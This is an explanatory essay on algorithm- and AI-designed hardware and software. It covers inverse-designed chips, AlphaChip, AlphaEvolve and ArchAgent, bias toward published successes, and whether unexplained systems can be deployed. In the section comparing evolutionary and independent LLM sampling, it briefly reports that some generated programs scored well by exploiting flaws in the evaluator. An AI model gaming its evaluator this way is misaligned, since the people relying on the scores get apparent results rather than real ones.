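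A radio-frequency chip needs metal structures to carry signals between the transistors and the antenna, and the shapes of these structures determine which frequencies get through. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers typically choose a layout first and then tune its dimensions.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University abandoned these templates. One way to do this is to divide the metal layer into small squares and let the program fill each one or leave it empty. A 16-by-16 grid has 2^256 possible patterns, or about 10^77. Simulating the electromagnetic behaviour of each pattern is slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict it.

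Karahan, Liu, Gupta and colleagues published their general method in *Nature Communications* in 2024. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, the method combined deep learning with an evolutionary algorithm and produced designs for antennas, filters and power splitters in minutes. The evolutionary algorithm proposed the candidates, and it could test so many only because a learned model replaced the simulator. In a later version, described in *End-to-End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design*, reinforcement learning chooses the circuit's arrangement, and a deep-learning method then generates the metal structures.

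The clearest published margin is for an amplifier by Liu, Karahan and Sengupta. It delivers 16.7 to 19.5 decibel-milliwatts (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) across 30 to 94 GHz. Its power-added efficiency, the signal power it adds divided by the power it draws from the supply, is 16 to 24.7 per cent. The researchers report that it covers a wider frequency range than any other published silicon amplifier for these frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20 per cent.

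The baseline is demanding because it includes the best work of many expert teams, and the amplifier was a physical chip. But the researchers chose the 20 per cent cut-off themselves, and it would exclude an expert's amplifier with a wider band and a peak efficiency of 19 per cent. The earlier designers may also have been aiming for something else, such as more power or a smaller chip, and might have produced a wider band if asked.

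*AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) repeats a broader claim from Sengupta's article in *IEEE Spectrum* that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The measured result supports the bandwidth claim for amplifiers above the cut-off. It doesn't establish that one chip holds the record on all three, which would be surprising because designers usually have to trade them off against each other.

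Other groups have also built amplifiers with unconventional layouts. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports chips with peak efficiency above 30 per cent and about 54 milliwatts of output in an area under 0.08 square millimetres. Iterative algorithms chose the metal shapes and transistor sizes. These chips are more efficient than the Princeton amplifier, but they work in W-band (75 to 110 GHz) and don't have to cover everything from 30 GHz up, so the two results can't be ranked.

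A team at Chalmers University in Sweden built two prototypes for *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026). Their search, much like Princeton's, used a genetic algorithm to try patterns on a learned emulator, so the approach isn't limited to one laboratory. In all these cases, people still decided that the circuit should be an amplifier, which factory process to use and which qualities to score.

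### Photonic parts "500 times smaller"

Photonic chips guide light through narrow channels rather than electrons through wires. In May 2026 a team from Harvard University and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light reported three types of silicon nitride part in *Nature Communications*: a splitter that separates colours, a sorter that separates spatial patterns of light, and a mirror. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* describes them as about 500 times smaller than conventional designs. Live Science, in the headline of *'Beyond human intuition'*, instead described them as 500 times smaller than engineers "could ever imagine".

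Neither account identifies the conventional parts, and the comparison isn't in the team's earlier preprint, *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The preprint reports light loss and crosstalk (light that ends up in the wrong channel) but not the figure of 500, and the team didn't build conventional parts alongside its own.

The figure of 500 could be a ratio of areas or of lengths. The splitter is about 5 micrometres across, so the conventional part would be a square about 112 micrometres on each side if the ratio is of areas, or 2.5 millimetres long if it is of lengths. Area is the more natural reading, but an engineer who wanted to check the claim would have to guess which was meant.

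Size alone is also a poor guide to whether a part is better. The mirrors are about 11 micrometres long and reflect up to 98.5 per cent of the light. At that rate, 22 per cent of the light would remain after 100 reflections, compared with 90 per cent for a mirror that reflected 99.9 per cent.

The usual way to make a mirror on a chip is a Bragg grating, a row of regularly spaced ridges that each reflect a little light. In the ideal case, where no light scatters away, a grating of length L reflects a share

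R = tanh²(κL)

where κ is the strength of the reflection per unit of length. Going from 98.5 to 99.9 per cent requires κL to rise from 2.79 to 4.15, so the grating has to be about 49 per cent longer. In return, the lost light falls to a fifteenth. Somebody building a cavity that has to hold light for a long time might happily accept the longer mirror. A fair comparison would fix the reflectivity and the range of wavelengths, then ask for the shortest mirror.

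The team used gradient-based optimisation, not an evolutionary search, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components*. They also set firm manufacturing limits, including a minimum feature size of 80 to 100 nanometres and tolerance for fabrication errors. Kiyoul Yang, who co-led the work, considers inverse design practical only when the optimisation includes such limits.

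The results are therefore good evidence that hand-drawn shapes leave out useful compact designs, which supports that part of Thompson's case. They aren't evidence that evolution is the best way to find such designs.

They also don't show that engineers should discard familiar structures. *High-Performance Wavelength Division Multiplexers Enabled by Co-Optimized Inverse Design* (2025) describes a splitter that combines a shape computed by inverse design with Bragg gratings, a human idea. Its designers measured crosstalk below −40 decibels, meaning less than one part in 10,000 of the power leaks into the wrong channel.

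Live Science reports that Bi's team has tested the parts individually but hasn't yet combined them into a complete circuit. Densely packed parts may interfere with each other, so we don't yet know how much space a finished chip would save.

### A disputed case and a disappointing one

The best-known dispute over a baseline concerns AlphaChip, Google DeepMind's reinforcement-learning program for arranging the blocks of a chip. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that AlphaChip has contributed to three generations of Google's AI processors and that DeepMind calls its layouts "superhuman". The chips are in production, which is strong evidence that the layouts are good enough to use but weaker evidence that no other method could have produced better ones.

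Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's public code against other methods in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, generally did better than Google's code. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who had worked on AlphaChip, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had used much less computing power than the original work.

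Both sides have a point about fairness. Google's method learns from earlier chips, so a test that leaves out that training isn't testing the method Google uses. But a company that lays out many similar chips can spread the cost of the training, while a customer with only one chip can't. Each side may be right about a different kind of customer. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the production chips because they can't rerun Google's internal comparisons.

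Failures are harder to find, but one hobby project provides an example. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes how Janne, who had almost no experience of antenna design, adapted a gradient-based photonics tool to design oddly shaped antennas for circuit boards. The few that Janne built behaved roughly as predicted, but their performance was unimpressive because of the designs themselves rather than a large reality gap.

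Some readers suspected that the antennas were little more than dummy loads, resistors that absorb a transmitter's power as heat. A dummy load reflects almost nothing, so it would get an excellent score for matching while barely transmitting. Another reader pointed out that Janne's score also penalised low radiation efficiency. That penalty guards against the problem only if it is large enough and the simulator calculates efficiency correctly, and an expert would know to check both.

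### The cases side by side

| Case | Search | Constraints people kept | Baseline | Reported margin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | Evolution | Four identical arms, size and weight limits | Contractor's helix, aimed at a different pattern | 93% efficiency against 38% for a pair | Prototypes measured in a test chamber |
| 4-bit multiplier | Evolution from a conventional circuit | Two-input gates, exact answers | Textbook circuit | 57 gates against 64 | Gate count |
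| Larger logic circuits | Evolution with proofs of correctness | Unchanged function | SIS, an old design program | 37.8% fewer gates on average | Gate count |
| Approximate circuits | Evolution | Fixed amount of hardware | Other approximate circuits | Varies with the permitted error | Calculation |
| Princeton amplifier | Inverse design with a learned model | Factory process, choice of specification | Published silicon amplifiers above 20% peak efficiency | Widest frequency range, 30 to 94 GHz | Chip built and measured |
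| Silicon nitride parts | Gradients | Minimum feature size, tolerance for errors | Not named | "About 500 times smaller" | Parts built and measured separately |
| AlphaChip | Reinforcement learning | People design the blocks it arranges | Human layouts and other programs | Disputed | Production chips, rival reruns |
| Janne's antennas | Gradients | Flat circuit board | None built alongside | None claimed | A few boards built |

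Experts' templates excluded useful designs in several of these cases. The antenna and the amplifier come closest to a measured win over professional work, but evolution was mainly responsible for only the antenna and the digital circuits. All the clear wins are in narrow tasks where a program can score designs quickly and accurately. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher whom Tom's Hardware interviewed, similarly sees AI's value in specific, often mundane parts of the process, such as turning engineers' informal descriptions into formal ones.

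### How publication favours successes

A team whose search produces an ordinary amplifier has little to publish, so published results are a biased sample. Suppose that 20 teams each build a device by search, and that these devices are on average as good as the expert baseline, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The best of the 20 will typically be about 9 per cent better than the baseline. If only that team publishes, search will appear to be 9 per cent better than expert design, even though it is no better on average.

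The same thing can happen inside one project. Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each of their two algorithms and did not collect statistics across repeated runs. This was reasonable for engineers who needed one good antenna, but another team can't learn from their paper how often to expect such a result. A figure given as "up to" some amount also describes only the best case. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported that one of its tools had reduced power consumption by up to 25 per cent for customers, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer deciding whether to buy the tool would need the average, including the chips where it made no difference.

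Researchers in evolutionary computing hold an annual competition for results that match or beat human work. Entrants argue for their own results, as Lohn, Hornby and Linden did for the ST5 antenna. The competition has encouraged people to compare evolved designs with human ones, but its organizers have no reason to collect searches that did worse than human designers.

Selection also affects the expert designs used for comparison. Liu and colleagues compare their amplifier with the best published ones, which are the successes of many expert teams whose failures also went unpublished. This makes their baseline harder to beat and offsets some of the bias. A contractor's single helix, by contrast, may be an average expert design.

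A competition could remove most of these problems. The organisers would give experts and search teams the same specification, factory process and number of prototypes, then publish every measurement, including the losers'. Some search teams would have to work within the experts' usual templates, to separate the effect of conventions from that of computing power.

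## Whether the search works for large systems and programs

The evolved circuits described so far are tiny by commercial standards. Thompson's tone circuit needed 32 cells and the improved multiplier has 57 gates, while a modern processor has billions of transistors. If free search works only at this scale, engineers could accept Thompson's findings and still design nearly all their products conventionally.

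### Why long genotypes are expensive

Without restrictions, the genotype for Whitley and colleagues' Lattice circuits would have been 82,944 bits long (96 blocks of 864 bits), 46 times as long as Thompson's. Each upload took about 3.5 seconds.

Even the easiest possible problem would take a long time at this length. Suppose that every bit has one right setting, and that each right setting adds a point to the score whatever the other bits do. A program flips one random bit per test and keeps the change if the score rises. When w of the n bits are wrong, the chance of a useful flip is w/n, so the average wait is n/w tests. If half the bits are wrong at the start, the whole search takes an average of

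n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n/2))

tests.

| Genotype | Average tests | Time spent on uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 bits | 13,300 | 13 hours |
| 82,944 bits | 930,000 | 38 days |

Useful mutations also get rarer as the design improves. Fixing the last wrong bit in the longer genotype takes an average of 82,944 tests, or more than three days. A higher mutation rate doesn't solve this, because a population can tolerate only a few mutations per genotype, however long the genotype is.

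The bits of a genotype interact in a physical circuit, which makes the search much harder. The longer genotype has 3.4 billion pairs of bits, and uploading a circuit for each pair would take about 380 years. Whitley and colleagues also could not split the work among several chips, because chips of the same model behave differently.

They shortened the genotype instead by limiting each block's inputs and functions, excluding the chip's longer wires, and switching off seven of the eight logic elements in every block. To make the search feasible, researchers who wanted to escape one set of restrictions had to impose another, which ruled out most of the chip's possible circuits.

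### Growing the task along with the design

Thompson and colleagues recommend Inman Harvey's Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms (SAGA) for designs whose final size nobody knows in advance. The search starts with a short genotype and a simple task, such as steering a robot away from walls. Once the population can do this, the engineer makes the task a little harder and lets some mutations lengthen the genotype slightly. Selection keeps the longer genotypes that do better, and the cycle repeats.

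The population stays genetically similar throughout, like a biological species. In an ordinary genetic algorithm this would be a sign that the search was nearly over, but in SAGA the species keeps moving through a growing design space. Thompson and colleagues point out that a random starting population can't cover a space of designs with no upper limit on length. They also argue that length has to grow gradually, because the score of a ten-component design is a poor predictor of how a twenty-component one will perform.

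Evolution in nature also went from short genotypes to long ones, but without anyone choosing the tasks. An engineer using SAGA has to choose them, and if the robot's first task rewards a kind of circuit that can't be extended to handle the second, the population may have to undo its progress.

### Encodings that reuse instructions

A direct encoding describes every part of a design separately. If it describes a table as four separate leg lengths, a search can't easily make the table taller, because lengthening only one leg makes it wobble. All four lengths have to change by the same amount at once. At Thompson's mutation rate, four specific bits would flip together about once in 200 billion copies.

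An indirect encoding describes how to build the design and can use the same instruction several times. If the instructions are "make a leg 70 centimetres long" and "repeat four times", one mutation to the length changes all four legs. The human genome must work somewhat like this, since a few billion letters of DNA can't list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. The software that evolved NASA's antenna used a simple form of reuse by making four copies of one arm.

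Reuse could shorten the Lattice genotype enormously. Suppose it described four kinds of block in full and then used two bits per position to choose between them. It would need

4 × 864 + 96 × 2 = 3,648 bits

which is 4.4 per cent of the original length. However, it could no longer express a circuit that needs five different kinds of block. An indirect encoding makes regular designs easy to reach and irregular ones difficult or impossible, so it helps only if good designs are regular. Simon would have recognised the bet, because repeated parts are also a large part of what makes complex systems easy to describe.

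### Keeping different designs alive

Long searches often get stuck because the population fills up with variations on one mediocre design. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search avoids this by rewarding each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones instead of for getting closer to the goal.

In a maze, for example, the program could record where each robot stops. A new robot's novelty is its average distance from the k nearest recorded stopping points:

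novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

With k = 2, a robot that stops 3 and 5 metres from the nearest two stopping points scores 4. One that stops 20 and 40 centimetres from them scores 0.3. The program breeds from the most novel robots, adds some of their stopping points to the record, and repeats until a robot happens to reach the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit can trap the population in a dead end near it, but novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for going there. In Lehman and Stanley's simulated mazes, novelty search worked much better than rewarding closeness when the layout was misleading. It is less promising when there are endless ways to be different and nearly all are useless.

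MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, keeps both the score and the variety. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses one or more features, such as weight and height, and divides their ranges into cells.
2. The program tests some random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, then copies and mutates the design there.
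4. It tests the new design and measures its features.
5. If the matching cell is empty or holds a worse design, the new one takes the place. The program then returns to step 3.

This would help with the delivery drone, which improves only if it gets both the larger battery and the stronger motors. Suppose there are two cells, one for light drones and one for drones with the heavier battery. At Thompson's mutation rate, the program needs about 670 offspring to produce a drone with the larger battery but not the stronger motors. That drone scores 4 and the original scores 5, but the new drone survives because its cell is empty. The program then picks it as the parent half the time, so one of its offspring should get the stronger motors after about 1,330 more tests. The total is about 2,000 tests, compared with roughly 50,000 for the ordinary population described earlier.

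This success depends on the engineer's choice of cells. If the map sorted drones by colour, the battery-only drone would compete directly with the original and lose. With 100 occupied cells instead of two, the battery-only drone would supply only one parent in 100, and the search would take about 67,000 tests.

### Letting a language model write the variations

Computer programs are particularly hard to evolve because most random changes to their text stop them from running. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human-written text and code, can generate changes that usually make sense.

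Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success with this method. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In eight dimensions, each point has eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, which makes 6,561 points. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, there are nine points and at most four can be chosen.

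A direct encoding would use one bit per point. FunSearch instead evolved a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program, the skeleton, then took the points in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. The search ran in a loop:

1. The database held several separate populations, called islands. The system chose an island and drew two programs from it, favouring short ones with high scores.
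2. It put both in a prompt in order of score, labelled as version 0 and version 1, followed by the opening line of version 2.
3. The language model wrote the rest of version 2.
4. An evaluator ran the new program and discarded it if it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer.
5. If the program survived, the system stored it on the same island with its score.

From time to time, the system emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a leading program from a surviving island. The experiments used about a million samples from the model and produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest previously known had 496.

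The researchers report that showing the model two programs worked better than showing it one, and that adding more helped little. They also found that writing a skeleton by hand improved the results because it focused the model on the difficult part, although it might exclude some programs.

For cap sets, the skeleton doesn't exclude any of the best answers. Given any cap set, a function could rank its members above everything else, and the skeleton would then choose all of them first. This is the best kind of human constraint, because it also removes a great deal of work. Engineers can rarely prove that a constraint such as a clock or a module boundary leaves the best designs available.

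### From one function to whole programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop but can change entire files in any programming language. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user provides a problem statement, an initial program (typically a naive one), and an evaluator. Gemini models then propose edits to programs from the database, and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database can use islands or MAP-Elites, with features such as program length, to balance variety against performance.

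The system's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that scientific and AI programs multiply constantly. The textbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so his method works at both levels and takes

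7 × 7 = 49

multiplications. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, along with improvements to other matrix sizes.

This is a clear example of a modular solution that wasn't the best one. Multiplying general 2-by-2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, so any method that treats the two levels separately needs at least 49. To reach 48, the search had to find a method that doesn't divide the problem this way. The modular solution was still good. It needed only about 2 per cent more multiplications than the new one, and it was found by one mathematician instead of a large computing system.

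Google DeepMind (2025) says that AlphaEvolve has also improved its data centres, chip design and AI training. Outsiders can check the mathematical results more easily than these company claims, and they have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a generally available cloud product since July 2026, according to an update to its launch announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

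The loop runs automatically, but setting it up can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) says that the user typically has to provide the evaluator. To use the system, people therefore need to be able to say exactly what a good answer is.

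### Designing parts of a processor

Processor design is a harder test of scale because each evaluation is slow. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor may need again soon, and the policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. A full simulation could take more than 12 hours, or two to four days for a processor with several cores. The researchers therefore scored candidates on much shorter simulations and checked the best ones on longer simulations.

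On recordings of programs from Google's data centres, running on four cores, two days of search produced a policy that completed 5.3 per cent more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier one. On SPEC 2006, an older and heavily studied set of test programs, running on one core, 18 days of search produced a gain of 0.9 per cent.

Human designers had worked on the SPEC programs for years, and the search improved only slightly on their policies. On Google's programs, Mockingjay, their leading policy for SPEC, was 9.5 per cent slower than discarding whatever had gone unused for longest. The 5.3 per cent is therefore a gain over policies that people had not tailored to those programs. The search, however, developed its policies using shorter runs of the same 11 workloads used in the final test. Engineers with the same recordings might have closed much of the gap, though Gupta and colleagues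 expect that it would have taken them months.

The ArchAgent paper estimates that the system reached its SPEC results three to five times faster than people had developed earlier policies. This figure compares elapsed time and relies on estimates from the earlier designers. It doesn't compare the cost of computing with the designers' salaries.

The researchers also tested which parts of the SPEC policy mattered. Two mechanisms provided most of the gain. One protects data the processor uses often, and the other makes the cache admit new data less readily when too many requests miss. Two further mechanisms helped only when all the others were present, like the drone's battery and motors. An engineer testing them separately would have discarded them, with very little loss in performance.

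People supplied a lot of the design. The search began with Mockingjay's source code because starting from a simple policy was too slow. The researchers limited the policy's memory to 48 kilobytes and penalised long programs to keep the results understandable. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that people came up with new ideas and guided the model, which did much of the detailed development.

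*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tackled the larger problem of designing three prefetchers, one for each of three levels of cache. Prefetchers predict what data a processor will need and load it early. The original system had trouble making progress when it evolved all three together, partly because an improvement at one level could cancel a gain at another.

The researchers divided the problem by evolving one prefetcher at a time. They began with the first level, nearest the processor, because human entries in a design competition had gained most there. When progress slowed, they froze that prefetcher and did the same for the second level and then the third. Further runs optimised all three together, starting from the best individual designs.

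The result beat the competition's human-designed winner, BertiGO, by 0.3 per cent overall after about two months of search. It did better than BertiGO on single-core processors. Where memory bandwidth was scarce, it improved on the competition's baseline by 4.6 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for BertiGO. On multi-core processors it lost to BertiGO by about 1.5 per cent. Multi-core tests were so slow that the researchers introduced them only in the last stage of the search.

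This is good evidence for Simon's argument, because a search with a powerful language model and Google's computers still needed someone to split a three-part problem. It also supports Thompson on a narrower point, because the researchers didn't trust the division completely and added a stage to look for improvements that involved more than one part.

### How much of the gain comes from evolution

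A language model can write good programs without evolution, so to credit the evolutionary loop with a result, researchers have to compare the loop with asking the model many times and keeping the best answer. This comparison is often missing. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that optimise recommendation and ranking software, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

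Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and a budget of $20 per problem. In their simplest method, they asked a model for independent programs. In another, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and asked for more. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and random selection did so on six.

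ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change. AlphaEvolve's published results were also much better on at least one problem. It fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, while the simple methods fitted 438, though its budget was probably much larger. Still, a method without selection by score did about as well, which weakens the case for attributing these systems' success to selection.

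How people set up the problem had a larger effect. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions in a form that was easier to optimise, all their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. This result supports Thompson's belief that better solutions lie outside the usual space, but experts had to enlarge the space before any of the programs could find them.

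The cost of each attempt matters too. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and their number largely determines the cost of using it. An evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt included earlier programs. The table shows the evolutionary systems' best scores divided by those from independent sampling, so 1.00 means no advantage.

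| Task | Equal number of attempts | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading points out in a triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling work for language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures exclude some programs that scored well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. The comparison also ended when the evolutionary systems were still improving but independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution. The triangle problem shows that repeated improvement can be well worth the effort, although on the other four tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edited one.

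Comparisons based on few runs can also rank systems wrongly. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, also by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), the system that ranked worst on one task with a single run ranked best with 40 runs.

The results in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) favour evolution more clearly. The paper describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 attempts. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. But Oved's team criticises this kind of comparison, which gives both methods the same number of attempts.

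Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs to find where the improvements came from. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to help. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

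The researchers then took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and used a standard optimiser to tune their numerical settings, with only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the whole evolutionary run. Evolution had found useful structures early, but much of the rest of the run went on tuning that the optimiser could do as well with fewer tests.

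### Whether language models narrow the search

A language model learns from programs that people wrote, so it is likely to propose similar ones. This makes most of its proposals usable, but it could also bring back the human design habits that unconstrained evolution was supposed to avoid.

ArchAgent provides some evidence of this. Gupta and colleagues had to vary the wording of their prompts to get sufficiently different answers. In the two-day search on Google's programs, the system discarded all the main components of Mockingjay, but the policy it arrived at was very close to SHiP, another human design, with changes that made it learn faster and confuse fewer instructions with one another. Gonzalez and colleagues likewise say their prefetcher offers "limited novelty" and see the models' strength as combining existing ideas.

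Good combinations can still be hard for people to find. The largest single gain in one of the prefetcher searches, 4 per cent, came when the system combined ideas that had developed in separate populations. Some of the best design's ancestors also scored worse than their own parents. Evolutionary search is supposed to be good at combining ideas and at building on designs that are worse at first.

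Showing that a language model narrows the search would require comparing it with a classical evolutionary algorithm on the same problem. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares the two on codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A genetic algorithm that used the language model's way of describing codes found codes that could store a total of 1,037 units of quantum information, after 14,000 evaluations. The language model found codes that could store a total of 704 units, after 213,000 evaluations.

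But the genetic algorithm got its higher total from codes that can't correct even a single error. Its score didn't include the strength of the protection, so the search didn't favor stronger codes. According to the paper, the language model's own scores had also overestimated that strength. The comparison shows that a classical algorithm can still be very efficient at increasing whatever it is scored on, but it doesn't show which method explores more widely.

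The programming language imposes a more basic restriction. ArchAgent's candidates are C++ programs that run in a simulator, which represents caches and clock cycles but not voltages or stray electromagnetic effects, so no change to such a program could produce Thompson's tone circuit. These systems search only among designs that already obey the main conventions of digital hardware, and their success is therefore little evidence of whether engineers should abandon those conventions.

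Because FunSearch works in a human language, researchers can also read its programs and use what they learn to narrow the search, a benefit that Thompson's bit strings lacked. In a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch produced a program that raised a known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a further gain 4.5 times as large as the first.

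## Two views on deploying systems that cannot be explained

Researchers could read FunSearch's programs and learn from them. Nobody has fully explained how Thompson's tone circuit works, although anyone with the right chip can measure how well it performs. An engineer who wanted to put such a circuit in a product would have to decide whether good measurements were enough without an explanation.

Most of the debate about deploying systems that cannot be explained comes from medicine and criminal justice, where the system is usually a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from examples instead of following rules somebody wrote. Much of the debate also applies to evolved hardware, because in both cases an automated process adjusted the system until it scored well.

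### Three kinds of missing explanation

Some systems have an explanation that nobody has found yet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out what it does in the body.

A system may also have no explanation in terms of parts with functions. A grandfather clock does have one, since the pendulum keeps time and the hands display it. A physicist can calculate how a hundred weights joined at random with springs will move when shaken, but no single spring has a function.

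A system may also produce an output without giving reasons for it. Anyone can understand how a lottery machine works, but it gives a losing player no reason why another ticket won. A bank manager can give reasons for refusing a loan even though nobody can explain how her brain reached the decision.

People confuse knowing how a system works with knowing the reasons for its decisions, but the two matter to different people. An engineer who has to repair a system wants to know what each part does, while an applicant who has been refused a loan wants reasons for the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that showing a model has been reliable overall is different from justifying one decision to the person it affects.

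### The case for relying on performance

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge a diagnostic system mainly by its accuracy compared with the alternatives, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system misses 20 cancers in every 1,000 and a simple one misses 50, a hospital that picks the simple one leaves 30 more of every 1,000 cancer patients undiagnosed.

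London cites medicine as a precedent. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. The official label for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still lists its mechanism as unknown. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In London's view, careful testing is more trustworthy than theory where people understand the causes poorly, as they often do in medicine.

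For some tasks, no explicit method is available. People recognise faces easily but can't write down rules for doing it, so a demand for explicit rules would leave engineers without face recognition. Evolved programs can also be useful when nobody can explain how they work. In MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), the investor Steve Jurvetson describes a program evolved by the computer scientist Danny Hillis that sorted numbers well, although its code was inscrutable. Sorting is an especially favourable case because a short conventional program can check every answer, whereas nobody can check a cancer diagnosis that quickly.

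In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) argued that people want interpretability for other purposes, such as detecting discrimination, and can often achieve those purposes by other means. A regulator can compare a lending model's errors to find out whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men, without knowing how the model works. But the regulator will find only the differences that somebody thought to measure.

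In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support this side with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparison with known answers and experimental data, checks that the results aren't an accident of how the model was built, a history of use, and expert judgement.

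They limit this claim. An algorithm might reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor would give antibiotics at once, while another would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, but they can't decide which risk to take from its accuracy alone.

### How far the medical precedent goes

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. This difference makes aspirin a weaker precedent than it looks. A manufacturer could address the difference by freezing the algorithm and testing every new version, but the world around a frozen algorithm still changes. In their example, an algorithm correctly treats a patient's postcode as a warning sign because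 there is a toxic factory nearby. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may start to overestimate how serious cancer is in patients from that postcode, and some of them may have unnecessary surgery.

Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment. London would also recommend such trials, so the example supports repeated testing at least as much as it supports explanation. Still, a doctor who could see that the model used the postcode, and knew the factory had closed, could correct the mistake without waiting for a trial.

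Testing a model on old records can miss dangerous errors, as a well-known pneumonia case shows. Rich Caruana and his colleagues found that a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been sending the asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Suppose 5 per cent of these patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent without it, while 10 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on the records will learn the 5 per cent figure, and a test on more records from the same hospitals will confirm it. A hospital that uses the model to decide who can go home will then send home the asthma patients, who most need care.

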